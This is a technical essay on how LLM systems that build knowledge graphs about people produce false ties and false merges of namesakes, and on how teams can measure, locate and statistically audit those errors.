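| The 50 co-mentions | False tie in at least 1 document | In at least 2 | In at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 independent documents | 64% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 5 different documents, 10 copies of each | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 copies of one document | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Copies make a false tie less likely, because the system has fewer separate chances to make an error. But when it does make one, ten documents appear to support the false tie, so a rule that counts documents will accept it. If the team removes the duplicates first and then requires support from two of the five different documents, the risk falls from 10% to 0.4%.

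Such rules also discard true ties. Requiring five documents would drop 64% of the executives and directors with recorded contact in the Epstein files.

The same arithmetic applies when one person appears with many strangers. If Orr appears once with each of 50 unrelated people, he has a 64% chance of being falsely linked to at least one of them. The two-document rule works very well here because no pair appears together in a second document.

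*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports an extraction error rate of roughly 2% for a research system that builds a knowledge graph as it reads. In the system's first pass over 100 research tasks, an LLM extracted 6,014 records, of which 2.4% were faulty. About 1.5% went beyond the evidence, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning. But these are shares of the claims reported, while the 2% in the calculation is a share of the co-mentions of unrelated people. A team has to measure the rate for co-mentions itself.

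### Repetition as evidence

A model can repeat the same error across documents even when none of them are copies. If it assumes that any lawyer and defendant on the same court calendar are lawyer and client, it could infer the same false relationship from 50 different calendars. The average could still be 2% even though the model is nearly always wrong about a few pairs.

In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) measured how a record's accuracy relates to how often it is repeated. At Google, they ran 12 extraction programs over more than a billion web pages and got 1.6 billion different records. They checked these against Freebase, the fact database mentioned earlier, wherever it had an answer. About 30% of the checked records were right, and accuracy was nearly the same for records found on only one page.

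Accuracy rose slowly as records were extracted more often. Counting each program's reading of each page as a separate extraction, records extracted 100 times were right about 60% of the time, and those extracted 1,000 times were right about 75% of the time. If the readings had been independent, 1,000 of them would have left almost no doubt that a record was right. Agreement between different programs was better evidence of accuracy. Among records extracted equally often, those found by at least eight programs were on average 70% more accurate than those found by only one.

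Dong and colleagues then built a method that weighed all this evidence, and examined 20 records that it rated as certain but Freebase contradicted. Ten were acceptable, mostly because Freebase was incomplete or less specific. Freebase was wrong about one, and another was hard to judge. The remaining eight were real mistakes, and in each case one or two programs had made the same error on many pages.

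Different programs can also share a faulty part. Many of the 12 used the same entity-linking software, so they could mix up the same two people even when their results otherwise looked independent. A team that asks three different LLMs to check a claim has the same problem if all three receive a record in which Rita Voss has already been misidentified as Richard Voss.

### Learning from its own output

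A system can also create repetition by treating its earlier conclusions as evidence. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL, a program that read the web around the clock and retrained itself on the facts it had accepted. The design called for its four components to make unrelated errors. If two components are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong at once only 1% of the time. NELL accepted a fact if one component assigned it high confidence or if several produced it, and it never withdrew a fact.

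After 67 days NELL had accepted 242,453 facts. People checked 100 from each third of the run.

| Rounds of learning | Facts accepted | Precision | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Some of the decline may have occurred because NELL found the easy facts first. But compounding errors are also a likely cause, since all four components drew on the same store of facts and one wrong entry could cause errors in all of them. The figures also provide little evidence about relationships in particular, because 95% of the facts only assigned things to categories, such as rivers or professions.

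The software around an LLM that summarizes documents can create a loop in which one error makes the next more likely, even though the LLM doesn't usually retrain itself as it reads. Suppose the system wrongly records that Richard Voss interpreted for Orr. The next time "R. Voss" appears in Orr's papers, Richard looks like the better match because he already has a recorded tie to Orr, and that second match makes a third more likely.

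To prevent this, a team should store the system's claims separately from the documents and never count them as support for other claims. The team should also be able to withdraw a claim along with everything inferred from it. The system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* revises its graph when new evidence contradicts an entry, and in one case it corrected a cause and effect it had reversed. Such revision only partly protects private people, because documents seldom state that two strangers don't know each other.

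### What one false merge does

Suppose Richard Voss has 40 contacts, Rita Voss has 25 different ones, and nobody in one group is connected to anyone in the other. If the system treats Richard and Rita as one person, each acquires the other's contacts, creating 65 false direct ties. Each of Richard's contacts also appears to be two steps from each of Rita's, which adds 40 × 25 = 1,000 false two-step paths.

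An invented tie between Richard and Rita would do far less damage:

| Error | False direct ties | False two-step paths |
|---|---|---|
| The system invents a tie between Richard and Rita | 1 | 65 |
| The system merges Richard and Rita | 65 | 1,000 |

False paths accumulate faster as the system merges more namesakes. If it adds a Roger Voss with 30 contacts, each of those contacts gains a false path to the 65 people already there, which adds another 1,950 false paths. Merging ten namesakes with 20 contacts each would produce 18,000, because there are 45 pairs of namesakes and each pair contributes 20 × 20 false paths.

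A false split mostly removes information. If the system divides Richard into one person with 30 contacts and another with 10, it breaks 300 true two-step paths but creates no false ones. Losing a path can still hurt someone if it led to a correction.

### Distortion in real networks

Three studies measured these effects in co-authorship networks of scientists. Each started from a version in which software had separated namesakes using details such as co-authors and affiliations. The researchers then merged everyone with the same surname and first initial, a shortcut that earlier network studies had often used. The first column comes from *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?* (Fegley and Torvik, 2013), and the second from *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties* (Diesner, Evans and Kim, 2015). The third gives averages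 over the six networks that Kim and Diesner studied, but its distance figure leaves out biology, where merging joined small separate pieces of the network and raised the average distance from 2.4 steps to 7.

| Change after merging by surname and first initial | Biomedical papers | Brain research | Six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | −51% | −30% | −17% |
| Density: share of possible pairs who are connected | +291% | +97% | +48% |
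| Clustering: how often two contacts of one person are also connected | −83% | −51% | −39% |
| Average distance between connected people | −32% | −29% | −40% (five networks) |
| Assortativity: tendency of well-connected people to connect with each other | −94% | Not reported | −53% |

We would expect this fall in clustering from the Voss example, because a false merge creates many two-step paths between people who have rarely worked together. A simple count of connections would not have revealed the problem, since the count changed by only 2.4% in the brain research network.

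A stricter rule that compared both initials still left large errors in Fegley and Torvik's biomedical network. It cut clustering from 0.265 to 0.066, assortativity from 0.763 to 0.060 and average distance from 5.9 steps to 4.5. The average author appeared to have 24.9 co-authors instead of 16.8.

False merges can also make separate groups look like one community. In Kim and Diesner's biology network, the largest connected group contained 0.72% of authors before merging by first initial and 49% afterwards. Of the 60 best-connected authors, ten from each network, only six remained in the top ten after merging. In the brain research network, names such as "Wang, J" replaced all five leading authors on every measure of importance. A website that shows only the best-connected people when space runs out would therefore favour merged identities.

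False splits did much less harm than false merges. When Fegley and Torvik split people according to variations in their names, clustering rose only from 0.265 to 0.279. Merging then changed it by 15 times as much, though it involved only 3.6 times as many changes. They explain that the parts of a split person usually stay close together in the network, whereas a merge can connect distant areas of it. Splits and merges therefore don't cancel out.

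Diesner and colleagues found something similar in emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had 26 addresses, so he appeared as 26 people in a network of addresses. One of those addresses still ranked among the five most central on three of four measures.

Matching on a surname and an initial is much cruder than the methods current systems use, so the percentages don't apply to current systems. Still, Fegley and Torvik found that a relatively small number of early merges accounted for 80% of the change in average distance.

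Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, give a reason not to predict the size of such effects by calculation. They had LLMs extract club memberships from scanned registers of prominent families and compared the results with graphs that people had checked. When extraction was accurate enough, most measures of the whole network were close to correct. But when they simulated errors, the error models most researchers use didn't reproduce even the general direction of the distortions, and models designed to imitate the real errors overstated the distortions at least fourfold. Likewise, the 1,000 false paths show how a merge does damage, but they don't predict how much damage merges would do across a whole collection. Even if the network average is accurate, claims about Rita Voss may still be false if she is one of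 the few people the system merged.

### The merges that make a graph useful

A team might respond by merging as little as possible, but then it would lose much of the reason for building a graph. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a graph's entire advantage over ordinary retrieval comes from entity resolution. An LLM extracts records from each passage separately, so unless something establishes that the Orr in one passage is the Orr in another, the records from the two passages stay unconnected. Searching a graph without these connections amounts to picking the most relevant passages, which ordinary retrieval already does.

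Zheng and colleagues present this as a proposition, but call their reasoning an intuitive argument and "not a formal proof". It depends on three assumptions that may not hold:

- **The records contain the same useful information as the passages.** Extraction drops words such as "reluctantly" and sometimes whole denials, so a graph of islands could do worse than ordinary retrieval. It could also do better, if short records are easier to search.
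- **Passages have no other links.** Emails also have reply chains and attachments, which can connect passages without anyone deciding who "R. Voss" is.
- **A graph without entity resolution is a realistic comparison.** Popular systems, including GraphRAG, already join identical names. The experiments in *Less is More* compare that basic matching with more aggressive merging, so they don't test the proposition directly.

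Despite these objections, a system still can't combine a memo about "the tenant of 14 Mill Lane" with the lease that names her unless something establishes that both documents refer to the same house.

This also means that the same step creates both the useful connections and the false ones. Suppose a system makes 100 merges between documents and 95 are right. Each correct merge joins two groups of 10 contacts and creates 100 useful paths, 9,500 in all. The five false merges involve common names, which have more contacts, so each creates 1,000 false paths like the one between Richard and Rita. Then 5,000 of the 14,500 new paths, or 34%, are false, although only 5% of the merges are wrong.

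The experiments in *Less is More* could easily miss such errors. The method removed 40% of the entities by merging them, and an LLM judge compared answers based on the smaller graph with answers based on the original. The judge preferred the smaller graph's answers in 50% to 58% of the overall comparisons, depending on the system and documents. But it rated how comprehensive, varied and helpful the answers were, and nobody checked whether their claims were true. On two of the four document sets, removing as many as 70% of the entities did no visible harm. In one example, the software merged two machine-learning methods, naive Bayes and support vector machines, into a third, the decision tree. That may not matter to a reader who wants an overview of machine learning, but the equivalent for people would be merging two bankers into a third because all three work in finance.

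Merging affected the judge's scores, since random merges did worse than the proposed method. But answer scores don't measure the graph itself. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) cautions about its own results that faulty extraction or merging can create "plausible but unsupported graph connections" and that better retrieval doesn't show the graph is more factual.

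Zheng and colleagues also had an LLM remove doubtful records, which introduced a new identity error. They asked the LLM whether a record was reasonable given common knowledge, but didn't include the source passage. The LLM rejected a record about a defendant in a securities lawsuit, concluding that he wasn't real because he had the same name as a character in the television series *The Office*. It also rejected a borrower called Turtle because turtles don't borrow money.

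A team can test the proposition on its own collection by running one graph system three times, changing only how names are merged. In the first run, every name carries its passage number, so no names are merged across passages. The second run uses the system's own merges, and the third uses the correct ones. If the proposition holds, the first run should do about as well as ordinary retrieval. For each run, the team should count the true two-document ties found. It should also count the false ties reported between the contacts of different people who share a name, to measure the errors that the extra connections introduce.

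### Finding the stage that causes the errors

Reading false claims and classifying them can show where errors come from. Dong and colleagues classified 25 false records. In 11 of them (44%), a program had picked out the wrong words, such as taking part of an album's title for the artist. Another 11 (44%) involved the wrong entity, such as matching the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel. Five (20%) had the wrong relationship, such as calling a book's author its editor. Only one (4%) repeated an error on the web page itself. The shares add up to more than 100% because some records had several errors. With only 25 records, the true share behind each 44% figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to over 60%.

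Classifying errors doesn't show how many would disappear if the team fixed one stage. A record with two errors stays false until both are gone, and a bad scan may be the real cause of what looks like an identity error. A more direct test is to replace the output of one stage with correct answers and run the rest of the system again:

1. Take a generated collection, for which the team knows the right answer at every stage, and write 1,000 questions about pairs of people.
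2. Run the whole system and record which answers are wrong.
3. Replace one stage's output with the correct version, rerun every later stage, and score the same questions.
4. Restore that stage and do the same for the next.
5. Repeat the test with two stages corrected at once.

For text recognition, the correct version is the text from before the team printed and scanned it. For identities, it is the true grouping of the mentions. The correct relationships should refer to mentions on the page ("the R. Voss in line 3 met the Orr in line 4"), because a record that names Rita would also correct the identity. For the writing stage, supplying a correct summary would make every answer right, so the team can instead replace the writing model with a template that prints each record unchanged.

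The results below are invented.

| Stages corrected | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | – |
| Text | 270 | 40 |
| Identities | 230 | 80 |
| Relationships | 180 | 130 |
| Writing | 280 | 30 |
| Text and identities | 215 | 95 |
| Identities and relationships | 60 | 250 |
| All four | 0 | 310 |

Correcting the relationships helps most, but the improvement of 130 is an upper limit because no real model will be perfect. If a better extraction model removed half of the relationship errors, the team could expect an improvement of roughly 65.

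The rows with two corrections show how the stages interact. Correcting the text alone fixes 40 answers and correcting the identities alone fixes 80, but correcting both fixes only 95, not 120. On balance, either correction alone would have fixed 25 of the answers. For example, a scan may have turned "Rita" into "R", and either the right text or the right identity would have fixed the answer. Identities and relationships show the opposite pattern. Correcting them separately fixes a total of 210 answers, but correcting them together fixes 250, so about 40 answers needed both corrections, like the claim that Richard Voss dined with Orr. Testing only single corrections would therefore underestimate the gain from fixing both identities and relationships.

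The net figures can hide new errors. Correcting the identities might fix 95 answers and break 15, which also gives an improvement of 80. The new errors could arise because the system now connects 12 documents about Rita that it used to keep apart, and the writing model describes the longer list of co-mentions as a friendship. The team should compare the answers one by one. It should also run the unchanged system twice, because LLMs can give different answers to the same question. If 20 answers change between two identical runs, an interaction of 25 is weak evidence. Any wrong answers in the last row, where all four stages are corrected, point to a mistake in the questions or the scoring.

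Cai and O'Connor's experiment shows that the most important stage can differ from one collection to another. They ran all 28 combinations of four text-recognition systems and seven LLMs. The table shows, for two of each, how far the number of people and clubs in the extracted graph exceeded the true number. Many of the extra entries were misspelled or misidentified names.

| Register and text recognition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
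|---|---|---|
| Denver, Amazon Textract | 8.4% | 32.8% |
| Denver, Gemini | 2.1% | 14.9% |
| Tennessee, Amazon Textract | 7.3% | 62.1% |
| Tennessee, Gemini | 5.6% | 61.6% |

In Denver, better text recognition removed more than half of the excess with either LLM. In Tennessee, it made almost no difference to the weaker LLM, and only a better LLM helped. Both LLMs are now old, but a team could still waste money by upgrading the stage that mattered most in someone else's collection. These runs compared imperfect systems with each other, so they show which available option is better but not how much error would remain if a stage were perfect.

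With a real collection, people have to prepare the correct answers for a sample of pages. This works for text and relationships but can miss identity errors, because the system may have merged Richard's page with a page on Rita that isn't in the sample. The team should therefore trace every name in the sample through the whole collection before correcting the identities.

The stage with the most errors isn't always the one to fix first. If the 130 answers that depend on relationships mostly report a meeting where the documents show only a phone call, while the 80 that depend on identities attribute one person's crimes to another, the team should start with the identities.

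## Estimating the error rate of finished output

After fixing what it can, a team runs the system on the whole collection. The output may be a graph with a million relational claims, or thousands of summaries that contain as many. At one minute per claim, checking them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Checking a random sample takes days and shows roughly how many claims in the whole output are false.

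### What to count

The team first has to decide whether the error rate refers to claims, pairs, people or documents. Suppose a system writes three summaries that contain ten claims:

| Pair | Claims | False claims | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Orr | 5 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Orr and Pike | 3 | 0 | 1, 3 |
| Marsh and Orr | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lund and Marsh | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the ten claims (20%) are false. But two of the four pairs (50%) have a false claim, three of the five people (60%) appear in one, and two of the three summaries (67%) contain one.

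The error rate per claim is convenient for comparing two versions of a system, but the rate per person reflects the harm more closely. Hale's five correct claims lower the error rate per claim, even though everything the system reports about Marsh and Lund is false. To estimate the rate per person, the team has to randomly sample people instead of claims.

Error rates for larger units, such as summaries, also depend on how many claims each unit contains. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a summary with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim. A report that gives an error rate per summary should therefore give the average number of claims per summary.

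### A simple random sample

Suppose the team draws 400 claims at random from the whole output, and people check them against the documents and find that 36, or 9%, are false. Another sample might have given 7% or 11%, so the team needs an interval. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of checks. It works badly when errors are rare. If people check 30 claims and find no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the rest of the output may contain errors.

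Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, measured how often this happens by simulating 1,000 audits of graphs whose accuracy they already knew. On facts from YAGO, a general-knowledge graph, 99% were correct, and the textbook 95% interval contained the true value in only 20% of audits. On sports facts from NELL, the web-reading program, 91% were correct and the figure was 82%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which contained the true value at least 95% of the time on both:

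(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 36 false claims in 400, the interval runs from 6.6% to 12.2%. With no errors in 30, it runs from 0% to 11.4%.

The size of the output hardly affects the number of checks needed to estimate its error rate. Marchesin and Silvello needed an average of 116 checks to get within five percentage points of the true accuracy for 1,860 NELL facts, and 131 for a simulated graph of 101 million facts with similar accuracy.

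A margin of five points is common in this research but far too wide for claims about people, since in a million claims it means 50,000 either way. Even if a larger sample of 300 claims contains no errors, the 3/*n* rule implies that the error rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 false claims in a million. The Wilson interval puts the limit slightly higher, at 1.3%, because it allows for error in both directions. To show that a million claims probably contain no more than 100 false ones, a team would need to check about 30,000 without finding an error.

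A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated audits. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the particular interval contains the true rate. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) uses credible intervals, which can be read that way but require a prior, a starting assumption about the accuracy. Its method tries three neutral priors and keeps the shortest interval. For a five-point margin, it reduced the average number of checks from 114 to 96 on NELL and from 41 to 32 on YAGO compared with Wilson, but it saved nothing on a dataset with 54% accuracy. In audits that demanded more certainty, it saved up to 47%.

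Less neutral priors can reduce the number of checks much further. In one example, the analyst already knows that two similar graphs were 80% and 90% accurate, and the average number of checks falls from 222 to 63. But each prior carries as much weight as 100 checked facts. Most of the reduction comes from treating the priors as a substitute for checks on the graph being evaluated, which is a poor basis for reassuring the people it describes.

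### Sampling by entity

To check a claim about "Michael Jordan", a checker must first work out whether it concerns the basketball player or the computer scientist. Further claims about the same person then take less time. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) used this to shorten audits. Later studies adopted its estimates of 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check a fact. At those speeds, checking 50 facts takes 58 minutes if each concerns a different entity, but 29 minutes if they concern only 11 entities.

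Their method has three steps:

1. Draw entities at random, giving each a chance proportional to its number of claims.
2. Check a few randomly chosen claims about each one, usually three to five.
3. Calculate the accuracy for each entity, then average these figures.

Entities with many claims are more likely to enter the sample, so each sampled entity gets equal weight in the average. On a graph of 2.7 million facts about films, grouping checks by entity cut the checking time from 3.53 hours to 1.4 for the same margin of error of five percentage points. The saving was smaller on NELL (from 2.3 hours to 1.85) and almost nothing on YAGO, which needed so few checks that grouping them hardly helped.

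The savings may not carry over to claims about people, because errors about one person tend to occur together. If the system has merged Rita Voss with Richard, five claims about "Richard Voss" may all be wrong for the same reason, so checking all five provides little more information than checking one. Marchesin and Silvello's 2024 paper corrects for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

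Here *m* is the number of claims checked per person, and ρ measures how correlated the errors about the same person are. It is 0 if those errors are unrelated and 1 if the claims about each person are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which replaces *n* in the Wilson formula. The table applies Gao and colleagues' timings to five claims about each of 100 people.

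| ρ | Effective size of the 500 checks | Time when sampling by person | Time for an equally precise simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.7 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 0.1 | 357 | 4.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 0.5 | 167 | 4.7 hours | 3.2 hours |

Sampling by person stops saving time when ρ reaches about 0.26. Identifying someone in a box of letters may take much longer than 45 seconds, which would favour sampling by person, but a relational claim also has a second person to identify. A team can estimate ρ from the first 50 people it samples and then decide whether to continue sampling by person.

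A recent application to entity linking shows why comparisons of sampling methods should hold precision constant. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) checked 2,749 of 11,184 links between terms in medical abstracts and reference lists. They estimated an accuracy of 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, and found that grouping identical terms cut checking time by 29%. But that saving assumes the same number of checks with or without grouping. By the textbook formula, a simple random sample of about 130 links would have given the same margin of error with far less work.

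They grouped mentions by wording rather than by the entity the system had assigned, so the system's mistakes couldn't shape the sample. This approach is worth copying. For example, an auditor could group all mentions of "R. Voss" and decide afresh who each one refers to.

### Rare, serious claims

An overall error rate mostly reflects the most common kind of claim, which is usually the least harmful. Suppose an output of a million claims includes 5,000 about joint wrongdoing. A simple random sample of 600 would contain about three of them, so the team should instead sample each level of claim strength separately, for example by checking 200 claims at each level. Even a claim that two people are mentioned together can be false if one of the names refers to someone else with the same name.

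| Claim | Number in the output | False, of 200 checked | Error rate (95% interval) | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-mention | 900,000 | 2 | 1% (0.3%–3.6%) | 9,000 |
| Acquaintance | 95,000 | 30 | 15% (10.7%–20.6%) | 14,250 |
| Joint wrongdoing | 5,000 | 70 | 35% (28.7%–41.8%) | 1,750 |

The checkers found 102 false claims in 600, but the overall rate isn't 17%, because the sample contains far too many accusations. Each rate has to count in proportion to its share of the output:

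0.900 × 1% + 0.095 × 15% + 0.005 × 35% = 2.5%

A publisher could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2.5% even if more than a third of its accusations were false. Nearly all the uncertainty in the 2.5% comes from the co-mentions, so a team that wants a precise overall rate will check more of those and learn less about the accusations. The team could also check all 5,000 accusations, which would take about 97 hours at 70 seconds each, though accusations warrant more time.

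Dividing the output into groups can also save time if claims within a group are about equally likely to be right. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026), four LLMs vote on whether each fact is correct. The votes determine the groups, and people check a random sample from each. The estimate uses only the people's answers, so bad votes waste time but don't bias the result. Compared with sampling by entity alone, this cut checking time by 54% on NELL and 13% on DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia.

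Using the same LLMs' votes as the estimate gave poor results. DeepSeek-V3 put DBpedia's accuracy at 47%, but the true figure was 85%, and the other three models' estimates were also too low. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024) found that LLMs tended to overestimate DBpedia's accuracy, so a team can't assume that LLM estimates will always err in the same direction. The models in the 2026 study answered from memory, but they would need the documents to judge claims about private people.

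### Correcting an automatic judge

An automatic judge is an LLM that reads the documents and decides whether they support a claim. It can check a million claims, but it makes mistakes, so the share it flags is not the error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers, which would give a system that was always wrong an accuracy score of 30%.

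If people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, the team can correct for its mistakes. The formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLMs, uses three figures. Suppose a judge flags 12% of all claims, catches 85% of false ones and clears 95% of sound ones:

error rate = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%

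We can check this with 10,000 claims, of which 875 are false. The judge flags 744 of the false claims and 456 of the 9,125 true ones, for a total of 1,200, or 12% of all claims. So 38% of the flagged claims are true.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on figures that the team can only estimate. If the 95% comes from 200 sound claims, the true share could be anywhere from 91.0% to 97.3%, which alone would put the corrected rate between 4% and 11%. The divisor also matters, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the variance of the estimate grows with one over the square of the divisor. A judge that catches 60% of false claims and clears 60% of sound ones has a divisor of 0.20, so a given error in the numerator has four times the effect it had with 0.80. The formula can also return a negative error rate, as it would if the judge that clears 95% of sound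 claims had flagged only 4% of all claims.

A judge can agree closely with people and still miss false claims. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the majority of three annotators on 97.7% of 1,000 records, with a kappa of 0.80. Those two figures imply that only about 60 records were unsupported, if the model and the annotators rejected similar numbers. The model would then have passed about 12 of those 60, a miss rate of one fifth, which is still a good result but much less impressive than 97.7% agreement.

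A judge can also be better at one task than another. In *GRID* (2026), which builds graphs from cybersecurity reports, people agreed with 80.6% of a judge's decisions about whether extracted relationships were correct, but with 91.4% of its decisions about whether the system had found the expected relationships. A team that uses a judge to identify both false and missed relationships has to test it on each task.

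### Combining the judge with human checks

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, needs no separate figures for how many false claims a judge catches and how many sound ones it clears. The judge reads a large sample. People and the judge both read a small one, and the difference between their answers there corrects the large result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

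estimate = λ × judge's rate on the large sample + people's rate on the small sample − λ × judge's rate on the small sample

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 100,000 claims. In a separate random sample of 500 claims, people find that 40 (8%) are false. The judge flags 55 (11%) of the same 500, including 34 of the 40 false claims.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| People's 500 checks alone (λ = 0) | 8.0% | ±2.4 points |
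| Full weight on the judge (λ = 1) | 9.0% | ±2.0 points |
| Partial weight (λ = 0.6) | 8.6% | ±1.7 points |

With λ at 0.6, the 500 checks are as informative as about 970 would be without the judge. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, though a bad judge saves less work.

This guarantee holds only if people check a random sample of the same output and their answers are right. Teams can easily break both conditions. Suppose a team tests its judge on claims with inserted errors and finds that it catches 85% of them, but it catches only 50% of the system's natural errors because the judge and the system misread the same sentences. If 8.75% of claims are false, the judge will flag about 8.9%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula will turn that into an estimate of 4.9%. The team could not tell from these figures that the true rate was nearly twice as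 high. The same can happen if a team tests its judge on letters and then uses it on guest lists, or uses one set of test results to compare two systems that make different mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference avoids these problems as long as the human checks are sound. But if the checkers see only a record naming Richard Voss and a quotation that the system rewrote to include his first name, they will pass the claim, as the judge did. No formula can correct an error that the checkers, the judge and the system all make. Checkers need the original pages and a way to search the collection, and they shouldn't see the judge's verdict until they have given their own.

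### Consistency rules

Software can easily find some false claims. If the graph records a meeting in 2015 with someone who died in 2009, the date, the identity or the relationship is wrong, unless the mistake is in the document itself. Software can also flag a child with a directorship or a person in two distant cities on the same afternoon. These contradictions are often the first sign of a false merge, so a checker who finds one should look at everything the graph records about that person.

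Passing these rules is weak evidence that a claim is correct. *SurveyGraph* (2026) describes a graph of research methods linked by relationships such as "extends" and "improves". Of the 2,035 relationships with a confidence score of at least 0.5, 99.6% had the methods in the right chronological order. But an audit of 72 relationships found 28 unsupported, 32 partly supported and only 12 fully supported. A method can come after another without extending or improving it.

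Suppose a set of rules flags 2,000 of a million claims. The team checks 200 of the flagged claims and finds 160 false, then checks 400 random unflagged claims and finds 20 false.

| Group | Claims | Error rate | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 5% | 49,900 |

Four out of five claims flagged by the rules are false, but the rules find only 3% of the false claims. The team wouldn't know this without checking a random sample of the unflagged claims. *The WoW* (2026) describes a similar plan for a large graph of educational material. An LLM screens the graph, and experts review every high-risk item and a random 5% of the low-risk ones.

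The extraction model's own confidence can also guide which claims to check. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated reviews of relationships that LLMs had extracted from Re-DocRED. Of Qwen3.5-27B's 1,739 least confident claims, 1,521 were wrong, compared with about 1,010 expected from a random selection.

They also tested the shortcut of reviewing the entities that are most likely to be wrong and appear in the most claims. In graphs that joined about 500 documents, this left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the errors in place than a plan that also accounted for whether each claim would be right after the review. More than a quarter of the false claims needed several corrections, so fixing a single entity left them false.

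An older method, *KGEval* (2016), infers whether some facts are correct from checks on other facts connected to them. Gao and colleagues found that it needed 3.17 hours of human work on YAGO, compared with 0.44 hours for their own method, and that it gave no interval for its estimate. If an early check is wrong, the inferences from it may be wrong too.

### Estimating missed ties

A system that reports nothing makes no false claims, so an audit has to estimate recall as well as check the reported claims. Of the five setups that Lin and colleagues tested on Re-DocRED, the best, Claude Sonnet 5, found only 22% of the relationships.

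To find missed ties, people have to read documents about pairs that the system left unconnected. Suppose a collection has a million co-mentioned pairs, of which the system connected 50,000. The audit of those connections suggests that 84%, or 42,000, are real. The team draws 500 of the 950,000 unconnected pairs at random, and people find a relationship in 10 of them, or 2%. That implies about 19,000 missed ties:

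recall = 42,000 / (42,000 + 19,000) ≈ 69%

Ten in 500 pairs is consistent with a wide range of true rates, from 1.1% to 3.6%. That is roughly 10,000 to 35,000 missed ties, which puts recall between 55% and 80%. The team could narrow this range by drawing more pairs from letters and fewer from lists, then weighting the results as it did for accusations.

This estimate still leaves out pairs that never share a document, such as Orr and the tenant of 14 Mill Lane, and pairs in which a bad scan hid one of the names. People can check for relationships hidden by bad scans by reading a random sample of page images and listing every relationship they find. Planted pairs are the most practical test for relationships that depend on two documents, because randomly chosen pairs of people would almost never have one.

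### What the audit report must contain

Some claims will remain unsettled after checking, and the report should state how many. Lin and colleagues could not verify 10% to 19% of the extracted claims. Claude Sonnet 5's precision was 53% with the unverified claims excluded, 46% with all of them counted as wrong, and 59% with all of them counted as right.

The report also needs a measure of agreement between checkers. If they assign levels of claim strength, unweighted kappa counts every disagreement equally, so one between acquaintance and continuing association counts as much as one between a shared page and joint action. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes software for reviewing extracted relationships, recommends a weighted kappa for graded answers. With quadratic weights on the nine levels, a difference of one level counts 1/64 as much as the largest possible difference. Since a single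 level can separate a harmless claim from a harmful one, the report should also give the unweighted kappa for "supported or not".

An audit applies only to one version of the output. Gao and colleagues show how to update it with little work by treating each new batch of facts as a separate group and checking only a sample of that batch. This works if the old claims don't change. In a graph of people, new documents can trigger merges that change old claims, and the team then has to sample those claims again.

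The examples below come from the invented audits above, with a few figures added.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Output and version | 1,000,000 claims about 60,000 people, version of 3 March |
| Unit and definition of an error | A claim that the documents don't support at the stated strength, or for the people named |
| Sampling method | Random, 200 settled claims at each of three strengths; checkers searched the original pages |
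| Error rate for each strength | Joint wrongdoing: 70 of 200, or 35% (28.7%–41.8%) |
| Overall rate and number | 2.5%, or about 25,000 false claims |
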